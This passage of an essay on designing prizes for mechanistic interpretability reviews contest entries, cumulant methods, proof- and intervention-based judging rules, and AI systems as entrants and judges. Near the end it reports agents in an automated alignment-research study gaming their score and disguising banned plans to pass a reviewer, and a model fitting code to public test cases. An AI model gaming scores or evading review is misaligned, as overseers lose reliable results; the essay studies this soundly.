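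Some teams that relied on sampling also used the weights. Team SOX first used a quick analytic calculation to find neurons that are almost always off, which a program can ignore, and neurons that are almost always on, where the ReLU changes nothing. It then used its samples on the uncertain ones. Team Puffi calculated the averages at layer 9 from the weights, compared them with the sampled averages at that layer, and used the difference to correct the final answer. The team reported that this correction reduced the error by 17.6 percent, with a range of 7.8 to 26.3 percent.

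### Why cumulants failed at 32 layers

The organisers had "strongly" expected that the best possible methods would not use sampling. But hyojun_kwon reported that the organisers' own third-cumulant program was 46 times better than sampling at a depth of 4, but only 1.3 times better and unstable at a depth of 32. Adding fourth cumulants at a depth of 32 exhausted 122 gigabytes of memory.

Corrections that should have helped often increased the final error, so a participant who correctly improves one step of the calculation may get a worse score. hyojun_kwon found that an error in the mean passes from layer to layer without shrinking. Other errors partly cancel, so removing one can increase the total. When trim_qewas replaced the estimated variances with the true ones, the final error became 8.5 times larger.

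More detailed statistics also stop helping at some point. According to AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* (2026), the organisers said at a July town hall that adding higher cumulants helps at first but eventually makes the estimates diverge. They thought this mattered more for very narrow networks than for networks 256 wide, but amalgonim's tests suggest that it mattered in Phase 1 too. Even with exact cumulant values, accuracy in those tests was highest with cumulants up to the fourth and fell when higher ones were added.

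trim_qewas also measured how well these methods could do if somebody solved the problem of errors building up. True means and covariances at every layer would give a score of about 55 billionths. Adding each neuron's true third and fourth cumulants would bring it to about 8 billionths, better than any score left on the public board at the end. The statistics therefore contain enough information to win, and the difficulty is in calculating them.

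Team Puffi came closest to an advance on this problem with a second entry that recalculates the fourth cumulants in each layer from a few patterns of variation instead of storing them. The team reported 77 percent less error than the third-cumulant method and 48 percent less than the fourth-cumulant method, with about a two-hundredth of the latter's computation. The entry still scored about 1,650 billionths, 18 times worse than the team's own sampler. The team wrote in *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi* that it submitted the entry because it wanted to put effort into something more mechanistic.

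| Phase 1 entry | Method | Public score, in billionths |
|---|---|---|
| ednacob | Unpublished | 18.5 |
| Team Puffi, main entry | Fixed directions, corrected at layer 9 | 90.9 |
| kaileh57 | Fixed directions, with inactive neurons removed | 96.9 |
| skye_nygaard | Fixed directions | 155 |
| Organisers' comparison | Ordinary sampling | 647 |
| Team Puffi, second entry | Compressed fourth cumulants | 1,650 |

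Team Puffi's cumulant method scored worse than ordinary sampling. If Phase 1 had offered only score prizes, a team would have had no financial reason to develop it. Even with a contribution prize, the judges might have overlooked the method, because they planned to review roughly the top ten entries and said only that they might look at more.

### Entries that disappeared

For a time, two entries scored far better than all the others, at 0.095 and about 1.5 billionths. Their errors approached the random error in the organisers' reference answers, and nobody had explained how the entries worked. *A technique census of Phase 1* reports that both disappeared from the public board when the organisers rescored it, while nearly every other score stayed the same. jamesrahenry inferred the removal by comparing the two versions of the board, which do not show whether the entries broke a rule, exploited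 a flaw or fitted the public networks.

mliston told the organisers that their FLOP counter counted the multiplications in one operation but not the additions, which roughly doubled the effective budget. mliston's best public score, 86 billionths, relied on this flaw, so mliston withheld it from the private re-run. A score based on counted computation depends on the accuracy of the counter as well as the method, just as judging the Longitude prize depended on knowing where the test island was.

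After the rescoring, ednacob led with an error about five times lower than that of the 66,048 fixed directions. If kaileh57's theorem is a good guide to real networks of this width, a better choice of fixed directions cannot explain that gap. ednacob may have adapted the directions or their weights to each network. Two other teams had shown that the right adjustment could remove most of the error, but they could find that adjustment only by using the correct answers. A method for finding it from the network's weights would be worth more to the centre than several small gains in the score, but ednacob had not published one.

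### Phase 2: a shape that suits cumulants

For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks four times wider and half as deep to make cumulant methods more competitive. Measurements by jamesrahenry support the choice. A basic analytic method fell behind ordinary sampling before a depth of 24 in networks of width 64, but stayed ahead to a depth of at least 48 in networks of width 1,024. The Phase 1 networks happened to have a width and depth at which the two methods performed about equally.

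The new shape also meant that teams could no longer run the complete set of evenly spread directions, which had worked so well in Phase 1. For 1,024 inputs, the complete set has 513 groups and about 1.05 million directions, 16 times as many as the budget allows. Teams could still use part of the set or another sampling method.

The organisers also tightened the rules for counting computation. In Phase 1, a program could calculate outside the official counter, with a penalty based on the time it took. In Phase 2, they banned all uncounted computation, including compiled code and parallel processes, and allowed 0.4 seconds per network for bookkeeping.

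On 10 September, 504aldo published *Everything we tried*, which gives the full method and code of an entry then in tenth place among 139. The entry used no sampling. Each ReLU makes the distribution more lopsided, and the later weights carry that effect forward, so 504aldo tracked each layer's contribution separately. Calculating the effect of the next ReLU requires only two parts of the full table of third cumulants, which are the values for each neuron alone and the values that involve one neuron twice and another once. Those parts contain about a million numbers, instead of the more than a billion in the full table.

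| Version of 504aldo's entry | MSE, in billionths | Share of budget | Score, in billionths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' example, with covariances only | 3,930 | 2% (charged as 10%) | 393 |
| Third cumulants, rearranged to fit the budget | 44.6 | 50% | 22.2 |
| Shortcut for fourth cumulants | 22.6 | 49% | 11.1 |
| Final version | 21.3 | 25% | 5.4 |

The original third-cumulant algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the budget, so 504aldo first had to rearrange it to do the same work with fewer operations. 504aldo found the fourth-cumulant shortcut by noticing that much of the required information was nearly proportional to the covariances, with one multiplier for each layer, but did not know why. The pattern may be the most interesting result in the write-up, because a proof of it could apply to other networks and would help explain how random networks transform their inputs.

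Another participant tested the pattern and found that it held almost perfectly in the first layer but had nearly vanished by the fifteenth. That participant and 504aldo compared notes and found that they had measured different quantities. 504aldo also corrected a description that had confused the values before and after the ReLU. The exchange shows a benefit of publishing during a contest, since a score alone could not have revealed the mistake.

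504aldo put ordinary sampling at about 1,200 billionths on these networks, more than 200 times worse than the cumulant entry. The leader on 10 September was marius_binner, who had asked about the suspicious entry in Phase 1. By 504aldo's figures, marius_binner's program had an MSE of 17.1 billionths and used 15.8 percent of the budget, for a score of about 2.7. Team Puffi and two other leading teams used between 14.9 and 16.4 percent of the budget.

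504aldo said that the leaders' methods were unknown. The leaders' programs used about as much computation as 504aldo's would have used without the contributions from earlier layers, which took more than two fifths of its computation. Dropping those contributions would have made 504aldo's estimates about six times less accurate, so the leaders had apparently either found a way to keep the information with much less computation or did not need it. Either would be an advance on 504aldo's approach.

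The leaders in these September standings may not win the prizes. The deadline was still five weeks away, entrants were still changing their programs, and the organisers planned to correct flaws in the counter and rescore the affected entries before the private re-run. A participant said the winners would be announced on 15 November, and the original timetable listed a tentative workshop at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference on 11 and 12 December.

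Between the two phases, cumulant methods went from losing to ordinary sampling to beating it by a factor of hundreds, mainly because the organisers changed the shape of the network. Neither leaderboard is proof that one approach is better in general. The organisers could change the network because they had a second phase and a theory about where their method should work, whereas a sponsor with one fixed target would have paid for better sampling.

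### Why the best entrants kept quiet

jamesrahenry concluded, "Score prizes reward silence, contribution prizes reward publishing." amalgonim had scanned 1,405 graded submissions and found that 864 scored better than its own, nearly all without a public explanation. One team could make many submissions, but the figure is consistent with what happened at the top of the leaderboard.

A Phase 1 leader that explained a new method could lose part of its advantage in the larger Phase 2 contest, and could gain at most $10,000 and a small community prize for the explanation. 504aldo published early because it did not expect to catch the leaders. It was delighted when others copied its program, but a team in second place might not have been. A commenter soon counted 13 identical copies submitted under other accounts. Another participant, ranked around 80th, reduced the cost by about 3.5 percent by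 changing one number in the program, and explained the change.

The rules limit the secrecy by requiring winners to release their code under an open-source licence to collect a prize, much as Netflix required its winners to publish their methods. But this applies only to prizewinners, and only after the contest. Code can also produce the right averages without showing a reader why it works. The contribution prize rewards explaining why a method works, but it was smaller than the first prize for score in both phases.

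Publication helped entrants build on each other's work. Later teams adopted Team SOX's way of sorting neurons and credited the team. Other entrants tested their methods on a collection of 500,000 networks with reference answers, which keenanpepper had released. These are signs of shared progress within the contest, but it is too early to tell whether the ideas will count as conceptual progress.

### Tuning and language models

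A more efficient calculation and a better theory count equally in the score if they lower the product of error and compute by the same amount. Most of 504aldo's improvement came from theoretical changes, which made third cumulants practical to compute and provided the fourth-cumulant shortcut. Later work halved the score again, with almost no change in accuracy, by compressing old information and using a faster way to multiply tables of numbers, in which seven multiplications of smaller tables replace eight.

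Some entrants spent a long time on components that turned out not to matter. keenanpepper trained a network to propagate the statistics, with a learned component that related neurons to one another. After about ninety experiments, keenanpepper removed the component and found that the predictions changed only in the fifth significant digit. The component had accounted for 61 percent of the program's computation, but its lack of effect had not been apparent from the score.

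Language models did much of the work, as the organisers had encouraged. Claude wrote all of 504aldo's code, while 504aldo chose the directions, ran the experiments and decided what to submit. *Phase 1 write-up*, which describes a cumulant method that scored 997 billionths, says Claude proposed experiments, wrote the code and drafted the documents under a person's direction. andrei_bulzan reported using billions of tokens (the pieces of text that models process) and editing no code by hand.

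This made the contest cheap for its sponsor, because entrants paid for the models and tried hundreds of ideas. But violeta reported that GPT-5.5 had fitted a program to the public test cases, which a second language model detected. At least four teams also built the same complete set of 66,048 directions, and andrei_bulzan suggested that the models had led people towards similar solutions. If several entrants ask similar models for ideas, their attempts are less independent than those of the programmers in the TopCoder study, so more entrants may add less variety than they appear to.

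The centre asked entrants to say which explanations they had checked and which came from a language model. 504aldo labelled two of its explanations as unvalidated guesses by a language model, including one about the leaders' methods. Unlike a leaderboard, judges can take these labels into account.

The contest also did not cause all of the research it attracted. The centre already had a working method for wide networks, and said in July that it was trying to concentrate computation on the directions that vary most. 504aldo later used a related idea to compress information from old layers. The centre might have reached similar methods without the prize, especially if it had used the same language models. The detailed accounts of failures and the work on sampling directions are harder to attribute to its existing programme, since it had said it found sampling less interesting.

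A method can also beat random sampling on the score without being mechanistic. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) makes this point and also gives a counterexample to a stronger form of the centre's matching sampling principle, the conjecture that mechanistic estimates can always do at least as well as sampling. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads its samples evenly instead of drawing them at random, often beats random sampling without explaining anything about the network. The centre has only an informal definition of "mechanistic", so its judges still have to decide which entries qualify.

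## Rules that could decide whether a network has been understood

A precise enough definition of "mechanistic" would let a program pick the winner of a contest like the White-Box Estimation Challenge, so entrants would not need to trust a jury. Researchers have proposed or used at least six conditions that could serve as a winning rule, but an entrant could meet any of them without understanding the network.

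| Rule | What entrants submit | How the sponsor checks it | What it rewards | How to pass without understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match or beat sampling | A program that estimates average behaviour from the weights | Compare its error with that of sampling at equal compute | Cheap, accurate estimates | Choose better samples |
| Explain a tiny network fully | An argument for why the network performs as well as it does | Measure how much the argument leaves to chance | Complete explanations | Check every case by brute force |
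| Prove a performance bound | A proof that accuracy is at least some figure | Run the proof's calculation | Valid shortcuts | Find algebraic tricks that shorten the proof |
| Predict interventions | A simple algorithm matched to parts of the network | Edit activations on held-out inputs | Knowledge of causes | Make the matching flexible enough to fit anything |
| Recover a planted property | A trigger, rule or objective | Compare it with what the sponsor planted | Detection | Recognise traces left by the planting |
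| Beat simple methods on a practical task | A tool | Measure results on the task | Usefulness | Build a better tool that ignores the network's internals |

### Matching the accuracy of sampling

The matching sampling principle is the conjecture that a mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling, whose mean squared error after *N* runs is the output's variance *V* divided by *N*. As the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* puts it, every network has an explanation, no longer than roughly its list of weights, that lets a program achieve

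(estimate − true average)² ≤ *V*/*N*

with about as much computation as *N* runs of the network.

Suppose a detector labels a network's output catastrophic only if three independent conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸, so finding one by random testing would take about 10¹⁸ inputs. Someone who knew the structure could estimate each probability from about a million samples and multiply the results, using about 3 million samples in all.

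Those figures are rough, because a million samples contain one hit on average but none 37 percent of the time. A usable estimate might take a hundred times as many samples, which is still over 3 billion times fewer than 10¹⁸. Whether the three conditions are independent matters much more. If a single cause, such as a particular date in the input, can make all three hold at once, the true probability could be as high as one in a million, which is a trillion times the estimate. The hard part is therefore showing from the weights that the conditions are independent.

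The principle requires only that a program match sampling, because some behaviour has no pattern to exploit. For example, a network's output might depend on only 10 of its 100 input bits, with the output for each of their 1,024 combinations chosen as if by a separate coin toss. A program with time to check 512 of those combinations can do only slightly better than sampling.

The principle as stated so far has a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. The centre closes it by adding a random context, so that an explanation of limited length cannot list all the answers. For example, the program has to estimate the average output for inputs that begin with a randomly chosen string, and its error is averaged over many such strings.

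A prize based on this principle might not produce anything people could read. The centre expects that explanations may be as large as the network and just as hard to follow, but an algorithm must be able to use them.

The word "mechanistic" is harder to define. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, gives a working rule, which is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. The rule is very strict and applies to each part of a network as well as to the whole. Suppose a first analysis suggests an average output of 0, and a program then tries 100 of the million or so possible 20-bit inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampler would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic program with no structural reason to extend the pattern has to answer about 0.0001, because it can revise its estimate only for the inputs it tried. Two programs could return the same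 number, one for a good reason and the other by extrapolating, so somebody has to read the code to tell which program is mechanistic.

If the sponsor checks only accuracy, the prize can go to a better way of searching for inputs, as an experiment on small language models shows. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) compares methods for estimating how often a model's top choice for the next word would be a particular rare word. The true probabilities lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and each method could use about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model. The centre's best white-box method split the activations from each sample into two parts and recombined them, so that 1,000 samples stood in for a million. It beat plain sampling but lost to importance sampling, which picks inputs likely to produce the rare word and then corrects for having picked them.

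### The counterexample of December 2026

If nobody can define "mechanistic", a sponsor could look for a measurable property that stands in for it. Hilton and colleagues worked for about six months on one candidate, which they called finite cumulative squared error.

The idea is to add up a method's error over larger and larger budgets. For sampling, the total is *V*(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which passes 14*V* within a million terms and grows without limit. A method with a finite total must beat sampling by a margin that grows slowly with the budget. The researchers conjectured that a mechanistic method with a finite total always exists. If so, they might have been able to find mechanistic methods just by searching for methods with finite totals, a formal task that suits AI systems well.

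They found such methods for several problems, including estimating what fraction of assignments satisfy a random logical formula. Just as they were about to release the work, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which they checked in Lean and announced on 4 December. The counterexample makes the general conjecture very likely false, but it does not refute the weaker matching sampling principle.

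Methods that are not mechanistic can also pass this test. Quasi-Monte Carlo methods, for example, often have a finite total. A sponsor who had adopted this rule would have paid for some methods that explain nothing and, on other problems, would have required something that probably does not exist.

### Explaining 432 weights

Shrinking the network can also make the problem manageable. The networks in *AlgZoo* have between 8 and 1,408 weights and perform simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. Hilton treats an explanation of such a network as a mechanistic estimate of how well it performs. If a network chooses among ten positions, "10 percent accuracy" is a mechanistic estimate that can be made before any analysis, but it is a very poor one.

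The centre uses surprise accounting to decide whether an explanation is complete. An event with a probability of one in 1,024 carries 10 bits of surprise, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The researchers add the surprise of any coincidences the explanation relies on to the surprise that remains about the network's performance given the explanation. They consider the explanation complete if the total is no more than the number of bits of selection that training used to pick the network's weights.

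The smallest network they describe in detail has 10 weights and finds the second largest of two numbers, which is the smaller one. Its output is made of a few flat pieces that meet along straight lines, so they could work out each piece separately. They correctly estimated that the network makes about one mistake in 13,000. Estimating that rate by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of samples. The explanation used about 40 bits, plausibly as many as training had used.

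A network with 32 weights that works on three numbers needed shortcuts based on approximate symmetries. The researchers more or less understand it and used what they learned to build a version by hand, raising accuracy from 98.5 to 99.99 percent.

The network with 432 weights works on ten numbers and is right 95.3 percent of the time. The researchers found groups of neurons that track the largest number seen so far while leaving out a particular one. They extended this idea to build a larger network by hand, which is right 99 percent of the time. But they could not use what they knew to make a good estimate of the original network's accuracy. Readers who tried the puzzle had the same difficulty. One described in detail how the network's internal state spirals as it reads the list, and another asked whether the argument could produce an estimate from the weights alone.

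Estimating a network's accuracy is a good test because the question is unambiguous, and a sponsor can cheaply train new networks and measure their accuracy by sampling. Hilton (2026), in *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, calls estimates that match sampling a "practical intermediate target". A lucky guess could be right for one network, so he proposes adding noise to the weights and averaging the estimation error over many altered copies.

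Brute force is the main loophole. Checking every flat piece was a fair explanation of a network with 10 weights, but the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of steps a network takes. An entrant with enough computing power could still check every piece of a slightly larger network and learn nothing that helps with the next size up. A sponsor could detect this with surprise accounting, because checking so many pieces uses far more bits than training did. But the bit count depends on how a person divides an argument into steps, so the sponsor would need judges to agree on it.

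### Proving that a network is accurate

Explanations can also shorten proofs. For *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. A computer can prove a network's exact accuracy by trying all of the about 16.8 million possible inputs. The researchers looked for proofs that took less computation and guaranteed a minimum accuracy.

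They first worked out how the networks operate. A transformer gives each item in its input a share of attention, and these shares determine what it copies. In these networks, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it. If the two largest inputs are 31 and 30, for example, 31 gets about 77 percent of the attention, and the network mostly copies 31 to its output.

This structure allowed a shorter proof, because a network that is right on certain simple inputs with at most three different numbers must also be right on related inputs with four. An even shorter proof also used the fact that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size.

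| Proof | Computation, in FLOPs | Accuracy it guarantees, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simple inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the attention pattern | 2 million | 70.2% |

The researchers assumed the worst possible behaviour for parts they did not understand, so a mistaken explanation weakens the guarantee but cannot make it false. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for this reason, as a way to grade an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together. A sponsor could fix the amount of computation and pay for the strongest guarantee without knowing the right explanation beforehand.

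Worst-case errors add up quickly. If a network contains 100 unexplained errors, each of size 1 and random in direction, they typically total about 10, but a proof that covers every possibility must allow for a total of 100. When Gross and colleagues simplified several parts of a network at once, allowing for the worst case reduced the guarantee to almost nothing, though the actual errors were small. They suggested replacing worst-case proofs with arguments about what typically happens, which is the aim of the matching sampling principle. The Alignment Research Center funded both lines of work.

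An entrant could also improve a proof with general algebra. Separating a quantity's average from its variation before bounding it raised the guarantee from 34.9 to 70.2 percent with about the same amount of computation. Gross and colleagues knew where this trick would help because they had studied the networks, but an entrant could find such tricks by trial and error. Gross and colleagues also acknowledge that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights about the networks.

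### Predicting the effect of an edit

Someone who understands a machine should be able to predict what happens when a part changes. Causal abstraction turns this into a test. The entrant proposes a simple algorithm and says which parts of the network hold each of the algorithm's intermediate results. The sponsor then changes those parts and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

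Suppose a network adds three numbers, and an entrant claims that it adds the first two and then adds the third. The sponsor runs the network on 1, 2 and 3, and then on 4, 5 and 6. The sponsor then repeats the first run, but replaces the activations that the entrant says hold 1 + 2 with those from the second run, which should hold 4 + 5. If the claim is right, the network will output 9 + 3 = 12. The score is the share of these swaps, on inputs the entrant has not seen, that give the predicted answer.

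The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Aaron Mueller, Atticus Geiger and colleagues released in 2025, has a public leaderboard based partly on this test. One track scores methods on finding which connections in a language model matter for a task, and the other scores them on finding where the model stores a particular variable. On the second track, features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons, while a method trained to locate the variable did best.

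Unlike a correlation, a swap shows that activations cause an output. But the entrant chooses how to match the algorithm to the network, and a flexible enough matching can perform the algorithm's computation itself. Denis Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under fairly mild assumptions and with no limit on the matching, any network can be matched to any algorithm. In their experiments, language models with random weights passed the swap test perfectly, even though they could not do the task. A sponsor therefore has to restrict the matching, for example to straight directions in the activations, but this would exclude a correct explanation of a network that stores information in some other way.

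If the sponsor plants the properties to be found, the contest doesn't need an entrant's matching, because the sponsor already has the answer. But the trojan contests showed that entrants can win by spotting statistical traces, or can find real behaviour that the organisers didn't plant and would mark as wrong.

Judging entries by a practical task avoids arguments over what counts as an explanation. Martian wants interpretability tools that outperform simpler alternatives, and a sponsor could test for this by hiding dangerous behaviour in a model and counting how often each tool detects it. The result would be useful even if nobody learned why the tool worked. As a rule for buying understanding, though, this test has the same weakness as the trials of H4, which showed that the watch kept time but not whether anyone else could make one.

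### When the entrants are AI systems

AI makes any problem with a reliable score much cheaper to work on. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested this on ten faults in small language models, including deception and flattery. Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one graphics processor, and used the score to plan its next attempt.

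For comparison, 28 experienced researchers supplied 30 ideas for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours to develop them. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that on deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, compared with 20 percent for the human researchers.

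The comparison is biased in the agents' favour, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. The difference in cost is still large. Each agent used about $4 of computing per hour for its own reasoning, so five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $130, not counting the training runs. Human researchers received $150 an hour, or $1,200 for an eight-hour day. In an earlier study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues also found that AI agents outperformed people at training a strong model under a weaker model's supervision.

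These results depended on people choosing good measurements. When Chen and colleagues had agents optimise a single benchmark, the gains did not carry over to new tests, so the main experiment used three to five benchmarks for each fault and kept another hidden. Methods were also supposed to preserve the model's general abilities. They passed even though scores on following instructions fell for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, because the test used only 200 prompts, too few to distinguish a fall of that size from chance.

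The agents also looked for weaknesses in the scoring. A monitor flagged 39 of their 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26 of these, an agent had rerun the same method hoping for a luckier score. Others disguised a banned plan to get it past the reviewer. The agents' ideas were also often alike, and 98 percent of the methods for reducing flattery were based on the same earlier approach. Giving agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference.

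Chen and colleagues do not claim that this extends to problems without a good score, and they give eliciting latent knowledge as an example. They expect people to choose what to measure and agents to look for methods. The December counterexample supports this view. Hilton and colleagues estimate that their conjecture took about a person-year. They call this a strategic mistake even given what they knew at the time, because they could have predicted that AI would have a good chance of solving such a formal problem soon. They have since put more effort into conceptual work, writing and infrastructure.

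A sponsor might hope that AI could also judge the entries. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Discussing the scores and discarding judgments that researchers felt unsure about raised estimated agreement from 53 to 68 percent. Keeping only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points left 92 pairs, with estimated agreement of 77 percent.

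The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on about 55 of these pairs (60 percent), where guessing would give 46. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points, and almost every model's score could have come from guessing. Fable 5 did better, at 69 percent, when the proposals answered different questions. A reader of *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal and the model did little reasoning, so neither could judge the proposals carefully.

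Human researchers reached 77 percent only after Baig and colleagues had removed the close calls, which a prize jury would have to decide. The jury would have more evidence because it would see finished work rather than proposals. But finished explanations are longer, and AI systems could submit hundreds of them.

### A draft rule

A sponsor could combine several of these rules, so that an entry that exploits a loophole in one would probably fail another. A $1 million prize might work as follows, with figures that are only illustrative:

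1. The sponsor trains 400 networks with 432 weights each, 100 on each of four tasks. It publishes 200 of them, covering three of the tasks, and hides the others until entries close. Nobody outside knows what the fourth task is.
2. Entrants submit a program that reads a network's weights and estimates how often the network is right, both overall and under 20 conditions that the sponsor draws at random after the deadline. One condition might be that the largest number comes first.
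3. For each network, the program may use as much computation as 100,000 runs of that network. It may contain no more than one megabyte of stored data.
4. Across the hidden networks, its mean squared error must be no more than half that of the best of three baselines: random sampling, quasi-Monte Carlo and importance sampling.
5. Entrants also write an explanation of at most 20 pages. Outside teams that have not seen the program use the explanation to rebuild it, then predict how 200 edits will change the hidden networks' answers. They have to do better than control teams with the same weights, time and AI tools but no explanation.

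| Stage | Payment | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Plans | $200,000 | A panel chooses four teams and gives each $50,000 |
| Score | $200,000 | The program beats the baselines |
| Explanation | $250,000 | The outside teams beat the control teams |
| Use | $350,000 | After three years, a panel chooses the entry whose ideas other people have used most on problems outside the contest |

If a network is right 95.3 percent of the time, estimating that accuracy from 100,000 random runs gives a typical error of 0.067 percentage points. If random sampling were the best baseline, a winning program would need a typical error of at most 0.047 points. The sponsor could run each network a billion times to get reference answers a hundred times more precise than the sampling estimate.

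The early payments would fund entrants while they continued their work, as the Board of Longitude's advances did for Harrison. The last payment is open to every entrant, including those who failed the score test, so a memoir like Poincaré's could still win it.

### How the draft could fail

The draft's target may be too high. Hilton would consider just matching random sampling on the 432-weight network a major research breakthrough, but the draft requires half the error of the best of three methods. The $450,000 for the score and the explanation could easily go unclaimed. However, if the sponsor lowered the target to a match, a minor improvement in sampling would meet it.

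An entrant could also combine two unrelated pieces of work. A new sampler could win the score test, while a separate description of the networks helped the outside teams predict edits. Requiring those teams to rebuild the program does not prevent this, because they could rebuild a sampler from a clear description of it. The sponsor could ban sampling, but would then need either a definition of "mechanistic", which nobody has written, or a judge to apply Winer's working rule.

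Another problem is that the control teams' AI tools will improve during the contest. If a future model can predict the effects of edits from the weights alone, the control teams will score nearly as well as teams that have the explanation, and even an excellent explanation will appear to add little. Taking the tools away would restore the difference, but the test would then measure how much the explanation helps with predictions that AI tools can make without it.

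Testing explanations this way is expensive. Suppose four entries reach that stage, three teams of two people test each one, and three more teams serve as controls for all four. If everyone works for two weeks at $150 an hour, the 15 teams cost $360,000, more than a third of the prize. With only three teams per entry, one unusually able team could also decide the result.

Success on these networks might not carry over to larger ones. A method could rely on 16 neurons having only 65,536 combinations of on and off, far fewer than a language model has. The sponsor could hide some larger networks among the test cases, but nobody knows what size would rule out such methods while still allowing anyone to succeed.

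The final payment is closest to the working test for conceptual progress, but it is also the easiest to distort. Three years is a short time for a theory to spread, and people may cite a method because it won money. Entrants could also encourage friends to use their methods. The panel would have to separate real use from publicity, which the studies of recognition prizes could not do even with thousands of papers.

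The draft also rests on the assumption that a network's error rate is the right thing to explain. Someone who showed that a different quantity matters more would fail the score test. They could win only the final payment, three years later, and only if a panel agreed.
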